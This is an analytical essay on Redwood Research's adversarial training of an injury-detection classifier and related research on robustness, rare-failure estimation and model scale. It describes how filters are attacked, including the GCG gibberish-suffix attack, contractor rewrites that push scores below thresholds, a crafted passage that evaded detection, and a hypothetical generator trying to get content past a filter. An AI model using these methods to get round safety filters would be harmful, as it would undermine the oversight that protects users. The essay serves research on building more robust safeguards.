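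Such small probabilities matter when people can repeat a request. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the tested models, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it used its most likely wording. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

However, the check against ordinary sampling can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, because it used 10,000 samples per request and excluded requests for which none of these was harmful. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge the answers. Each estimate applies only to one exact wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. So a tester would still need a representative sample of requests to estimate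 the failure rate in ordinary use.

Redwood could have steered its generator towards injuries and reweighted the sentences to correct for the steering. People had to label about 40 harmless snippets for every injurious one, and this would have reduced that number. But the test would still have needed tens of thousands of injurious snippets, unless the steering also favoured the kinds that the classifier misses.

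Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test query, they measured the probability $p$ of a certain harmful output, even if that output never appeared, and converted the probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums and minimums, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given high score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

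When only 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Other forecasts predicted something closer to a failure rate: how often a query would exceed a fixed risk level that almost none of the test queries had reached. These were off by a factor of six or seven on average, which is useful for deciding whether a problem will appear after release but far too imprecise to detect a halving of the failure rate. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and it depends heavily on the ten highest-scoring test queries.

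Developers of a filter could try to extrapolate from the lowest scores it gives harmful texts, and estimate how many would fall below the threshold in a larger sample. The estimate would be least reliable for texts that the filter fails to recognize as harmful at all, since these may score near zero even if no harmful text in the original sample scored just above the threshold.

A third method, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that produce the most extreme responses, generates variations of these and repeats. The probability of the final event is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so four stages that each keep a tenth give a probability of one in 10,000. The method needs only the model's responses, and it estimated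 the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. It worked on ten open models and, for long answers, on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The prompts, however, come from a mathematical procedure that picks tokens using another model's vocabulary, and the probabilities depend on which model supplies it. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often people will encounter the behaviour. A computer can also measure the length of an answer automatically at every stage, but for an injury classifier, people would have to judge each time whether the text still described an injury.

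## Did the classifier learn the adversarial examples it was trained on?

After publishing the paper, Redwood Research ran a quick check on tool-assisted rewrites that it had kept out of training. At a threshold of 0.5, the model classified more than 99% of them as harmless, although labellers had marked 79% of the training rewrites as injurious. Redwood concludes that the classifier failed to fit its adversarial examples, and attributes this to the model's small size.

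The classifier did worse than guessing on the held-out rewrites, as it was right about a third of the time at best. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports that 67% of these rewrites were injurious, so a program that called all of them injurious would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

The paper also gives the share of training rewrites that were injurious as 62%, not 79%, and neither source explains the difference. Perhaps the 62% counts only "yes" labels, while the 79% also includes the "unsure" labels, which the team treated as injurious in training. The label mix is roughly consistent with this. When contractors began writing these texts, labellers answered "yes" to 40%, "unsure" to 30% and "no" to 30%. By the end, the split was 70%, 20% and 10%. A mix of early and late texts with 62% "yes" would have about 23% "unsure", which adds up to 85% rather than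 79%.

### Poor fit or poor generalisation

Redwood's conclusion doesn't follow from these figures alone. Fit is how well a model classifies the examples it trained on. The 99% comes from examples the classifier had never seen, and a classifier that had memorised every training rewrite could still fail on new ones. The 79% comes from the training set, but it describes the labels, not the classifier's answers.

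Several problems can lead to a high error on held-out rewrites, and each leaves a different pattern:

| Diagnosis | Error on training rewrites | Error on held-out rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | High | About as high |
| Poor generalisation | Low | High |
| Robust overfitting | Low and still falling | Falls at first, then rises as training continues |
| Ambiguous labels | Levels off near the share of wrong labels, unless the model memorises them | Can't fall much below the share of wrong labels |

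Telling them apart requires measuring both errors, ideally at several points during training. Redwood Research could have settled the main question without new labels by running the finished classifier on the 4,904 rewrites used to train it, but reports no such result.

### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, the error on training attacks keeps falling during adversarial training while the error on held-out attacks starts to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave the first detailed account in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained image classifiers against small changes to the pixels and tested them on attacked images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training procedure began to take smaller steps, then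 rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Over the same period, the error on unaltered test photographs fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so testing only on unaltered photographs would not have revealed the problem.

On ImageNet, a larger collection, the error on attacked images rose from 62.7% at its lowest to 85.5% by the end of training. Larger networks had lower errors, but the gap between their best and final errors remained. Stopping training early was the most reliable remedy. With 1,000 images held out to choose the stopping point, a smaller network ended with an error of 46.9%, close to its best of 46.7%. Rice and colleagues stress that the problem can't be detected from the training set, because the model keeps improving on it.

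If error rises on a different kind of attack, the model is generalising poorly between attacks. This can happen even if it keeps improving on new examples of the attack it trained on. Tamber and colleagues trained models that score texts, including rerankers, which put search results in order. Stronger training against one type of attack often had little effect on resistance to other types, and sometimes reduced it. For rerankers, training on paraphrases could weaken resistance to word swaps.

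Researchers disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. One explanation is that the labels become slightly wrong, because an altered image keeps the original's label even though the alteration may have made that label less certain. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that this can explain most of the overfitting, and reduces the overfitting by replacing the fixed labels with corrected probabilities from a model.

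*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the problem to examples that are hard to learn. Its argument starts with a simple two-category classifier, in which an example at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary produces a gradient of size roughly $1-\sigma(d)$. An attack of size 1 moves every example one unit towards the boundary. For an easy example at distance 4, the gradient rises from 0.02 to 0.05, but for a hard one at distance 1, it rises from 0.27 to 0.50. Adversarial training therefore concentrates on the hard examples.

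To test this, Lee and colleagues followed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images. When the network began to get more of these right under attack, its accuracy on attacked test images began to drop rapidly. Its accuracy on the easiest training images didn't change. They conclude that the network was memorising the hard images. Removing those images from training improved its resistance to attacks.

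Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. Removing the images with a small loss stopped the overfitting, while removing those with a large loss did not. Most of the overfitting came from images whose loss had become small only late in training. The two results may partly involve the same images, since a hard image has a small loss once the network has memorised it, but neither experiment shows this. Yu and colleagues also found no robust overfitting when the attacks were weak.

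Robust overfitting probably does not explain the injury classifier's results. The team trained it for a single pass, in which it saw each injurious snippet at most five times and each harmless one once, so it had little opportunity to memorise the rewrites. The image classifiers began to overfit only after about 100 passes, though the comparison is inexact because the injury classifier started from a model already trained on a great deal of text.

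### Ambiguous labels

Many of the rewrites were borderline, so their labels were less reliable than those of ordinary stories. If labellers made mistakes independently, their 10% disagreement rate on the adversarial test snippets implies that each labeller mislabelled about 5% of them. The training labels had fewer safeguards, since 89% of the training snippets were each checked by only one person.

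Wrong labels in the training data can make a classifier much more vulnerable to attack while having little effect on its ordinary test error. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gave some training images random labels and let networks memorise them. As the share of random labels grew, error on attacked images rose sharply, while error on ordinary images rose much more slowly.

Memorising noisy labels also has an unavoidable cost. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, define the robust generalisation gap as the average worst-case loss on new data minus the same loss on the training data. Let $\sigma^2$ be the part of the squared error that no model can remove, because the labels themselves vary. If a model's error on the unaltered training data is at least $\varepsilon$ below that level, then

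$$\text{Gap}_\rho \ge \varepsilon - 2L\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon} - L^2\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the allowed changes and $L$ limits how quickly the model's output can change with its input. If the noise accounts for an error of 0.10 and the training error is 0.02, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.08. With no attack at all ($\rho = 0$), the error on new data must exceed the training error by at least 0.08. For larger $\rho$ the formula guarantees less, although the actual gap may be just as large.

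Neither effect accounts for Redwood's result. A label error rate of 5% or 10% can't make a classifier rate 99% of the rewrites harmless when most are injurious. If the team did count "unsure" as injurious, that should have raised the scores.

Even a classifier that couldn't tell injurious rewrites from harmless ones could have done better by learning how common injuries were among them. If a share $\pi$ of the rewrites is injurious and the classifier gives all of them the same score $s$, its average training loss is

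$$-\pi\ln s-(1-\pi)\ln(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s=\pi$. With 79% injurious, the best single score is 0.79, for a loss of 0.51. A score of 0.01 for every rewrite would give a loss of 3.6. A classifier that had learned only that rewrites usually contain injuries would therefore have called nearly all of them injurious at a threshold of 0.5.

The injury classifier apparently hadn't learned even this. Most likely, it fit the training rewrites poorly, although its scores on them are still needed to confirm this. It could instead have memorised each rewrite without learning what they had in common, but that seems unlikely after a single pass.

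### Training choices that could cause poor fit

Tool-assisted rewrites made up only 3% of the final training set, so ordinary stories may have outweighed them in training. They made up a larger share of the injurious snippets, about one in seven. The team also repeated injurious snippets up to five times to bring their number closer to that of harmless ones. This raised the rewrites' share of the training examples to roughly 5% to 7%.

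The team tested whether this was too little. It included the human-written attacks three to five times more often, so the classifier could train on a single snippet as many as 25 times. In the final training set, this would have raised the share of rewrites to as much as a quarter. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* describes the effect on performance as "close to zero", but adds that the team collected no rigorous data on it.

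This is only weak evidence against dilution as the main cause, because the paper doesn't name the measure of performance. If the team looked at misses at the conservative threshold, there may have been little left to improve. According to the appendix, each classifier had a very low false negative rate on held-out examples of every kind of data it had trained on.

In another informal test, the team tried other loss functions, including some designed to reward correct decisions near the threshold. The resulting classifiers behaved much like the original.

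The paper reports no comparison between training on all the rewrites and training only on those in which the injury was clear, so the effect of borderline labels is unknown. It also reports no run with more than one pass through the data. More passes could improve a poor fit, but the image experiments suggest that a classifier forced to fit borderline examples may memorise them. Testing on held-out rewrites would show when to stop training.

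The way the team chose its final models may also have mattered. It compared the candidates by their misses on a mixture of 102,297 ordinary snippets and 3,500 snippets from attacks. If the team pooled them all, rewrites were only about 15% of the injurious snippets that counted, so the team could have rejected a model that was better on rewrites for one that was better on ordinary stories. The team also counted misses at a conservative threshold. A model that scored an injurious rewrite at 0.01 did as well as one that scored it at 0.99, so the selection did not favour models that recognised rewrites confidently. A software bug had also let 15 rewrites of validation snippets into the training set, which slightly affected the choice of models but not the final test.

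### How attacks could still take twice as long

If the classifier learned so little from the rewrites, it seems odd that the final version took twice as long to attack as the baseline. The two findings use very different thresholds, however. A score can rise from below 0.002 to well above it and still be far below 0.5. The scores in this table are invented to show how:

| Injurious rewrite | Score before training | Score after training | Result at 0.002 | Result at 0.5 |
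|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | Still missed | Still missed |
| B | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | Now caught | Still missed |
| C | 0.0015 | 0.0600 | Now caught | Still missed |
| D | 0.0018 | 0.2000 | Now caught | Still missed |

At the conservative threshold, training has cut the misses from four to one. At 0.5, the classifier misses all four both before and after.

The gap between the thresholds is clearer in log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is the classification head's output before the sigmoid. Rewrite B starts at −6.9 and has to rise by only 0.7 to reach the conservative threshold, but by 6.9 to reach the 0.5 threshold. A small amount of learning can therefore change many of the filter's decisions while leaving nearly every rewrite below 0.5.

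Redwood Research didn't publish the individual scores, so it can only be inferred that this happened to the injury classifier. The low false negative rate on held-out rewrites supports the inference. That rate must refer to the conservative threshold, because at 0.5 the classifier missed almost everything. Most of the injurious held-out rewrites must therefore have scored between about 0.002 and 0.5. Training on rewrites may not fully explain these scores, though. Contractors could submit a rewrite once its score fell below 0.05, so some may already have scored above 0.002 when they were submitted.

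In the recorded attack on the passage about searching a building for bodies, the score had fallen to 0.27 eight minutes into the 23-minute attack. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack would have succeeded by then. If a classifier gives such passages slightly higher scores, the attacker has to find more replacements, even if the classifier still rates the finished text as almost certainly harmless.

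## Does a small model explain the poor result?

Redwood thought the fit was poor because its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. That figure probably leaves out GPT-3's paraphrases, since it is close to the 6,396 texts that people wrote or rewrote themselves. Redwood had already given a similar answer to a reader who found the gains in its first announcement unimpressive. It said that about 4,900 tool-assisted rewrites were not many for a model with 304 million parameters, and that much larger models should learn far more from each example.

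Some of Redwood's experience counts against this explanation. Redwood chose the task partly because a fairly small model could do it. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* also reports that unaided people found the classifier harder to fool after the first adversarial training, which is why the team built its rewriting tool. In most earlier projects of this kind, unaided people could fool the model easily. A model of this size could therefore learn something from attacks, though perhaps not enough.

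Redwood also doubted that a larger model would have made the project much more informative. The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand that a scene involved an injury. A more capable model would have made fewer such mistakes and scored better, but Redwood thought this would have taught the team little about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

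Catching a smaller model's failures does not show that a larger model is robust. One reader gave GPT-3 the text plainly describing a death that the injury classifier had missed. GPT-3 failed to identify the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because the researcher had built the text to fool a different model. A fair test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tool and measure how long it takes to find a failure.

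### Robust fitting needs more capacity

The idea that adversarial training needs large models comes from image recognition. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of networks to read handwritten digits, doubling the size each time. The smallest had two filters (pattern detectors) in its first layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. Small networks like this could learn to classify unaltered digits accurately, but when they were trained against a strong attack, they ended up giving the same answer for every image. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

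A small network may be unable to represent the complicated boundary that robust classification can require. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but a robust classifier must also be right everywhere the attacker can move each point. The line may cut through the regions around the points, in which case the boundary has to bend around them. A network that can't represent such a boundary could still resist attacks by always giving the same answer, since no attack can change it.

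Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved a version of this claim. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it grows with the number of parameters and layers. Suppose there are $n$ training inputs, each described by $d$ numbers, and the classifier must be able to fit any labels they might have. The two bounds are

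$$\text{ordinary fit: } O(n\log n)\text{ is enough}, \qquad \text{robust fit: at least }\Omega(nd)$$

where $O$ and $\Omega$ mean that constant factors are left out. An ordinary fit has to be right only at the $n$ inputs themselves, while a robust fit has to be right at every point within a fixed distance of each one.

The factor $d$ appears because these surrounding regions are balls in $d$ dimensions. However we split a tight cluster of $d$ points in general position into two parts, one ball can cover the first part and a separate ball the second. A family of classifiers that can fit any two such balls robustly can therefore label the cluster in every possible way. Each cluster uses two balls, so $n$ balls are enough for about $n/2$ clusters, or roughly $nd/2$ points.

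For $n = 50,000$ small colour photographs of $d = 3,072$ numbers each, $n\log n$ is about 540,000 and $nd$ is about 154 million, roughly 280 times as large. This ratio is very rough because the constants are missing. The bound also covers every possible arrangement of inputs and labels, and real data are more orderly.

Gao and colleagues also proved that if the network is wide enough, adversarial training brings the loss under the training attack close to the lowest achievable worst-case loss. But the width their proof requires grows with the sixteenth power of the number of layers. For a network with 24 layers, that factor alone exceeds $10^{22}$, so the proof is little help in estimating how large a practical model must be.

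These results don't show that the injury classifier was too small to fit its rewrites. The rewrites were fixed texts with one label each, so learning them took only ordinary fitting. Robust fitting would have meant classifying every possible rewording of each snippet correctly. The classifier had about 1,800 parameters per training snippet, which should be ample for ordinary fitting. If size was the problem, it more likely limited how much the classifier could learn from a few thousand examples than how many labels it could memorise.

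### Robust generalisation needs more data

A network with enough capacity can still do poorly if it has too few training examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a large network fitted its CIFAR-10 training photographs even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test photographs correctly. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was only slightly lower for test images than for training images.

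Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple two-class problem to show that the shortage of data can be fundamental. Each input has $d$ features. Each feature has an average value of about 1 in size, with opposite signs for the two classes, plus random noise of size up to about $d^{1/4}$. With 10,000 features, the noise is about ten times as large as the signal, ignoring constants. One feature therefore gives little information, but a classifier that combines all 10,000 can learn from a single labelled example to be 99% accurate on unaltered inputs.

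An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes this. The simplest classifier averages the $n$ training examples, after reversing the sign of those from the second class, and uses the result as its weights. If there is only one example, the weights are mostly noise, and the attacker can exploit the noise in all $d$ of them at once. The total signal is about $d$, while the attacker's total effect is about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}/\sqrt{n}$, because averaging reduces the noise. The signal is larger when

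$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d^{5/4}}{\sqrt{n}} < d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n > \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

up to constant factors. Schmidt and colleagues prove that about this many examples are enough. They also prove that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, no learning method does noticeably better under attack than always giving the same answer. This limit applies to models of every size, so a larger network can't make up for the missing examples.

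However, the result depends on the problem. In a second version, every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value undoes any small shift, so one example is again enough. Images of digits are similar, since their pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed to classify digit images under attack.

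Text differs from both problems, and the injury classifier started from a trained language model, so it didn't have to learn everything from its rewrites. A larger language model usually starts with more knowledge, which could partly replace the missing examples. A language model that is too small and one trained on too few examples may therefore lack the same knowledge.

### Too small or badly trained?

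A small network may also be able to resist attacks but not learn to do so. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, argue that small networks often have robust weight settings that adversarial training fails to find. They point to earlier work in which researchers pruned (removed parts of) large networks and obtained small, robust ones.

Adversarial training is harder to carry out because the worst input depends on the current weights. A tiny change in the weights can make a quite different alteration the most damaging one, and the gradient, which tells the training procedure which way to adjust the weights, may then jump. For two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the difference between the gradients satisfies

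$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the allowed changes to the input, and the two constants on the right limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The first term shrinks to zero as the two settings of the weights get closer, but the second doesn't, so large jumps in the gradient remain possible, especially when $\varepsilon$ is large.

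In experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained against large adversarial changes to the images were slow to move away from their poor starting weights, and their weights were still fluctuating at the end of training.

Adversarial training can also disable a whole layer of a narrow network. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. An attack cannot change the output of a unit that always outputs zero, so adversarial training tends to favour such units. If all the units in one layer get stuck at zero for every training input, the earlier layers stop learning and the later ones give a constant output. The network then gives the same answer to every input, like the small digit networks, even if better weights exist.

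Liu and colleagues therefore started with no changes to the images and gradually increased the size of the changes allowed. For digits, this lowered the error under the training attack from 8.6% to 6.6%, and under a different attack based on random search from 19.6% to 16.8%. For photographs, the error under the training attack fell from 55.0% to 53.5% for one network, but only from 56.2% to 56.1% for another. These gains are modest, and none of these networks had collapsed to a constant answer without the gradual increase. The gains show that the training schedule matters, but the claim about small networks depends more on the pruning results. The network with the lower errors on photographs had fewer parameters, so parameter count is an imperfect measure of capacity.

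A lack of capacity is hard to distinguish from bad training. Either can cause a high error on the training attacks, and a larger model can help with either, since larger models are often easier to train. If Redwood had repeated its experiment with a larger model and succeeded, that would not have proved the original model incapable. Training the same model differently would be more informative, for example with more passes through the data or with attacks that become harder over time. If the model then fitted the rewrites, its size was not the limit, but if it still failed, the question would stay open because some untried method might work.

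Redwood varied the training settings across 25 runs for each classifier, but all used the same model size and a single pass. The jumping gradients probably didn't cause the poor result, because they arise when the attack changes along with the weights. Redwood's written attacks stayed fixed during each training run, and only the milder automatic perturbations changed.

### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

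Howe and colleagues tested the effect of size directly on language model classifiers. They used ten Pythia models, all trained on the same text, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion to classifiers. They repeated part of the work with Qwen2.5, a newer family, and adversarially trained its models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The classifiers' six tasks were to recognise spam, decide whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choose the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and choose the longer of two words. On some tasks, size made little difference to accuracy before any attack. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of emails correctly and the largest 99%. The gap was wider for film reviews, where the smallest model classified 86% correctly and the largest 96%.

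The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens to the text. At each step, it uses the model's gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. The appended text is usually gibberish. One attacked work email ended with a string that included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference.

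The researchers then trained the classifiers in rounds:

1. They attacked some of the training texts, using the current model, and added 200 attacked texts to a growing pool.
2. They put together 1,000 training examples from this pool and from unaltered texts. The first round contained 200 attacked texts, and from the fourth round on there were 800.
3. They trained the model on these examples, saved a copy and started the next round with a stronger attack.

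In later rounds, they favoured attacked texts that were recent or had a high loss. They also increased the attack from 8 to 64 search steps during training, because an attack of fixed strength almost stopped working once the model became robust. This resembles the gradual increase that Liu, Salzmann and colleagues recommend, though the aim here was to keep finding useful attacks.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, by which time the pool held only 1,000 attacked texts. With further rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

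Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, and therefore fewer examples, which supports Redwood's expectation. But they needed more computation, because the computation required to train on one example is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Each example takes about 1,500 times as much computation for the largest Pythia model as for the smallest. To keep total computation similar, the researchers planned only five rounds for the largest model and 60 for the smallest. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it during training but didn't increase it, since large and small models improved at similar rates.

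### Attacks the models had not trained on

Howe and colleagues also found that models trained against GCG with up to 64 steps resisted a 128-step version. The resistance carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, and larger models showed no clear advantage in this transfer.

Training on a weak attack, however, helped small models more than large ones. When the researchers trained models on random strings and tested them with GCG, the attack success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. The researchers suspect that small models start with such simple weaknesses that training on any unexpected string at the end of a text helps them, whereas large models need more sophisticated examples.

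Size mattered more when the attack string appeared somewhere other than the end of the text, where every model had seen it in training. When the string came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small models improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. The result also depended on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters coped with the new position when classifying spam but not when judging harmlessness. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, although the researchers ran this test only once for each model because it took a lot of compute. Even the largest models had learned a defence that depended on where the attack appeared.

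### The cost of attack and defence

A low attack success rate always refers to an attacker with a limited budget. Howe and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often, in a smooth and fairly predictable way, as the attacker spends more computation. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation, the trend is roughly

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, the task and the attack. If $a$ were 0.5, an attacker who spent 100 times as much would raise the odds of success tenfold, from a 2% success rate to about 17%. Adversarial training lowers the whole curve. On spam, a certain budget gave the attacker a 50% success rate before training and less than 10% after it, and the training took only 0.001% of the computation used to create the original language model.

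The researchers then calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, doubling the training computation meant that the attacker needed more, but less than twice as much, so the attacker gains if both sides double the computation they use. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attack appeared in a position that the model had not trained on.

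Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, and the two uses of compute also differ in kind, since the defender trains the model once while the attacker needs compute for each text. GCG also needs access to the model's weights, so the comparison overstates the attacker's power against most filters.

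### Why small models succeeded there

A classifier with 7.6 million parameters became robust in this study, while Redwood's, with 304 million, failed to fit its rewrites. Small size alone therefore isn't enough to make adversarial training fail. But the result doesn't refute Redwood's explanation, because the two classifiers had to learn very different things.

Howe and colleagues trained their models only against attacks that added a meaningless string to the end of an otherwise unchanged text. A model could resist these attacks by learning to ignore the end of the text, without understanding spam or film reviews any better. The models' failure against strings at the beginning suggests that they learned something like this. A small model can plausibly learn such a rule from 1,000 examples. Redwood's contractors could change any word, so the classifier could not have resisted their attacks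 by ignoring a single position or type of word.

The labels were also easier to learn from, because a spam email with gibberish added is still spam, whereas many of Redwood's rewrites were borderline. A program could also produce new attacks against the current model in every round, more cheaply than Redwood's paid writers could.

The scaling study also can't show whether a larger model would have lowered Redwood's random failure rate. Its tests used 500 unaltered and 500 attacked texts, enough to detect a fall in attack success from 90% to 5%. But even if a model classified all 500 unaltered texts correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 0.6%, far above the baseline injury classifier's miss rate on ordinary stories.

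The study makes it plausible that a larger model would have learned more from the same rewrites. It gives less reason to expect that a larger model would resist new kinds of attack, since even the 11.6-billion-parameter model was not reliably robust when the same type of string appeared at the beginning of the text instead of the end.

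## Why do severe failures survive?

Most of the misses described so far are hints of injury that a careful reader could overlook, but Redwood Research also found an obvious one. After the paper came out, a researcher used the rewriting tool to build a passage in which two people talk quietly about walking in a garden. In the last sentence, a man calls for patrol vehicles and secret movements before his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored the passage at 0.10%. Redwood reports that the search took around 40 minutes.

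This score is below all four classifiers' thresholds, so any of them would have let through a sentence with this score. Each classifier rejected about a quarter of the harmless ordinary sentences, all of which had scored higher for injury than the sentence about exploding eyes.

The passage is weak evidence about failures in ordinary use, because the researcher edited both its opening and its last sentence by hand. The filter only has to judge sentences that the generator proposes, and the generator might never write this one. It is also hard to tell how many separate weaknesses the team found. The paper's appendix contains a similar passage, which took about an hour to find. The opening is almost the same, but the man's heart explodes and his last words are about camouflaged ships. The two passages probably exploit the same weakness.

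Ziegler explained to Filan why the team allowed edits of this kind. It had considered training only on sentences that the generator would actually produce, but this would have given the contractors one more rule to follow. The team was also thinking about a future generator that might try to get something past the filter. Such a generator could pick any sentence the filter misses, however strange, so the filter's safety would depend on how hard those sentences are to find, and forty minutes is discouragingly short. The generator in the experiment wasn't trying to evade the filter, so the test on random stories is a better guide to how well the filter works on its output.

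### What Redwood asked contractors to write

Contractors using the same tool rarely produced such plain examples. Redwood Research calls most of their examples "rather borderline" and gives a typical one, in which a woman slits a man's throat after several attempts and her companion Raiden remarks that she made hard work of it. In the last sentence, she shrugs and replies that it had looked so easy yesterday. The throat-slitting doesn't count because it happens before the last sentence. The reader has to infer the new injury, which Raiden presumably inflicted the day before.

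Redwood blames its own instructions for the severe failures that survive. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. Surge AI, which supplied some of the contractors, described the job as trying to trick the model into mistakes, a standard that counts missing a hint of injury the same as missing a killing.

If $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for a text $x$, $s(x)$ is the severity of the injury and $s_0$ is the least severe case that still counts, the contractors' task was roughly

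$$\min_x\ f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x)\ge s_0$$

The score usually falls as an injury becomes less explicit, so the easiest way to lower $f$ is to lower $s$. A contractor can keep doing this until the text barely counts as injurious. In practice, contractors could stop once the score dropped below a fixed limit, but until then weakening the injury helped them and carried no penalty as long as the label stayed "yes".

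The tool also encouraged this, because it sorted replacement words by how far they lowered the score, and a word can lower it by disguising the injury or by removing part of it. The recorded attack described earlier turned the bodies in the building into a figure of speech. The tool's instructions asked for texts that were still clearly a "yes", but Redwood's definition of injury included a passing mention of someone's death, so a text could clearly meet it without being severe.

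Redwood thinks it should have rewarded severity, which turns the task around:

$$\max_x\ s(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)<t$$

where $t$ is the classifier's threshold. A contractor then gains nothing by softening a text that already passes, and has a reason to look for places where the score is low even though the injury is obvious. The researcher who found the exploding eyes was in effect doing this.

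Collecting such examples need not have been expensive. Contractors were paid about $8 for 13 minutes, so a thousand severe examples at 40 minutes each would cost about $25,000. This estimate is optimistic because the 40 minutes come from one successful search by a researcher who knew the project well. A contractor who found one such trick might also have submitted a thousand slight variations of it.

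### Why borderline examples need not fix a blind spot

Redwood Research finds it unsurprising that severe failures survived, because the team had not trained the classifier on any like the exploding eyes. The classifier must have seen other severe injuries, since the baseline's training data contained more than 15,000 injurious snippets, many of which the team had found by searching for violent words. But the data lacked severe injuries in the kinds of passage that the classifier misread.

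A text can score low for reasons unrelated to the severity of the injury it describes, so training on borderline examples may not be enough to prevent severe failures. If the score always rose with severity, a classifier that had learned to reject a hint of a throat-slitting would also reject a plain description of one, and anything worse.

The weights in the classification head show how such a mistake can survive training. When the head trains on a text with the correct label $y$ (1 for an injury, 0 otherwise), the weight of feature $j$ changes by

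$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,\big(y-f(x)\big)\,h_j$$

where $h_j$ is how strongly the feature is present and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. If a feature is absent, $h_j$ is zero and its weight stays the same.

The classifier might wrongly treat a tender conversation as strong evidence that nobody will get hurt. The contractors' rewrites are mostly about fights, so they lack this feature, and training on them doesn't change how much weight the classifier gives it. The classifier may learn that "yesterday" can point to an earlier injury, but that doesn't help it recognize a man's death in the middle of a tender conversation about a garden.

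This is a simplification, because a real network also changes its features during training, so what it learns from hints can carry over to plainer texts. Training could also make the classifier more likely to flag any text, which would catch some severe failures but also flag many harmless sentences. There is little sign of this, since the final classifier raised slightly fewer false alarms on ordinary snippets than the baseline did.

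The team suspected early on that the classifier had several separate concepts of violence. One member guessed that there might be about 20, and that training would have to find each of them. An early version of the classifier accepted a sentence in which the narrator drops her baby while running. The same team member thought the model probably didn't classify dropping a baby as an injury. If so, training it on thousands of examples of disguised stabbings would not have fixed the error.

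Still, Redwood presents its explanation as informed speculation. Nobody on the project trained a second classifier on severe examples to see whether the failures went away.

### Were the remaining failures milder?

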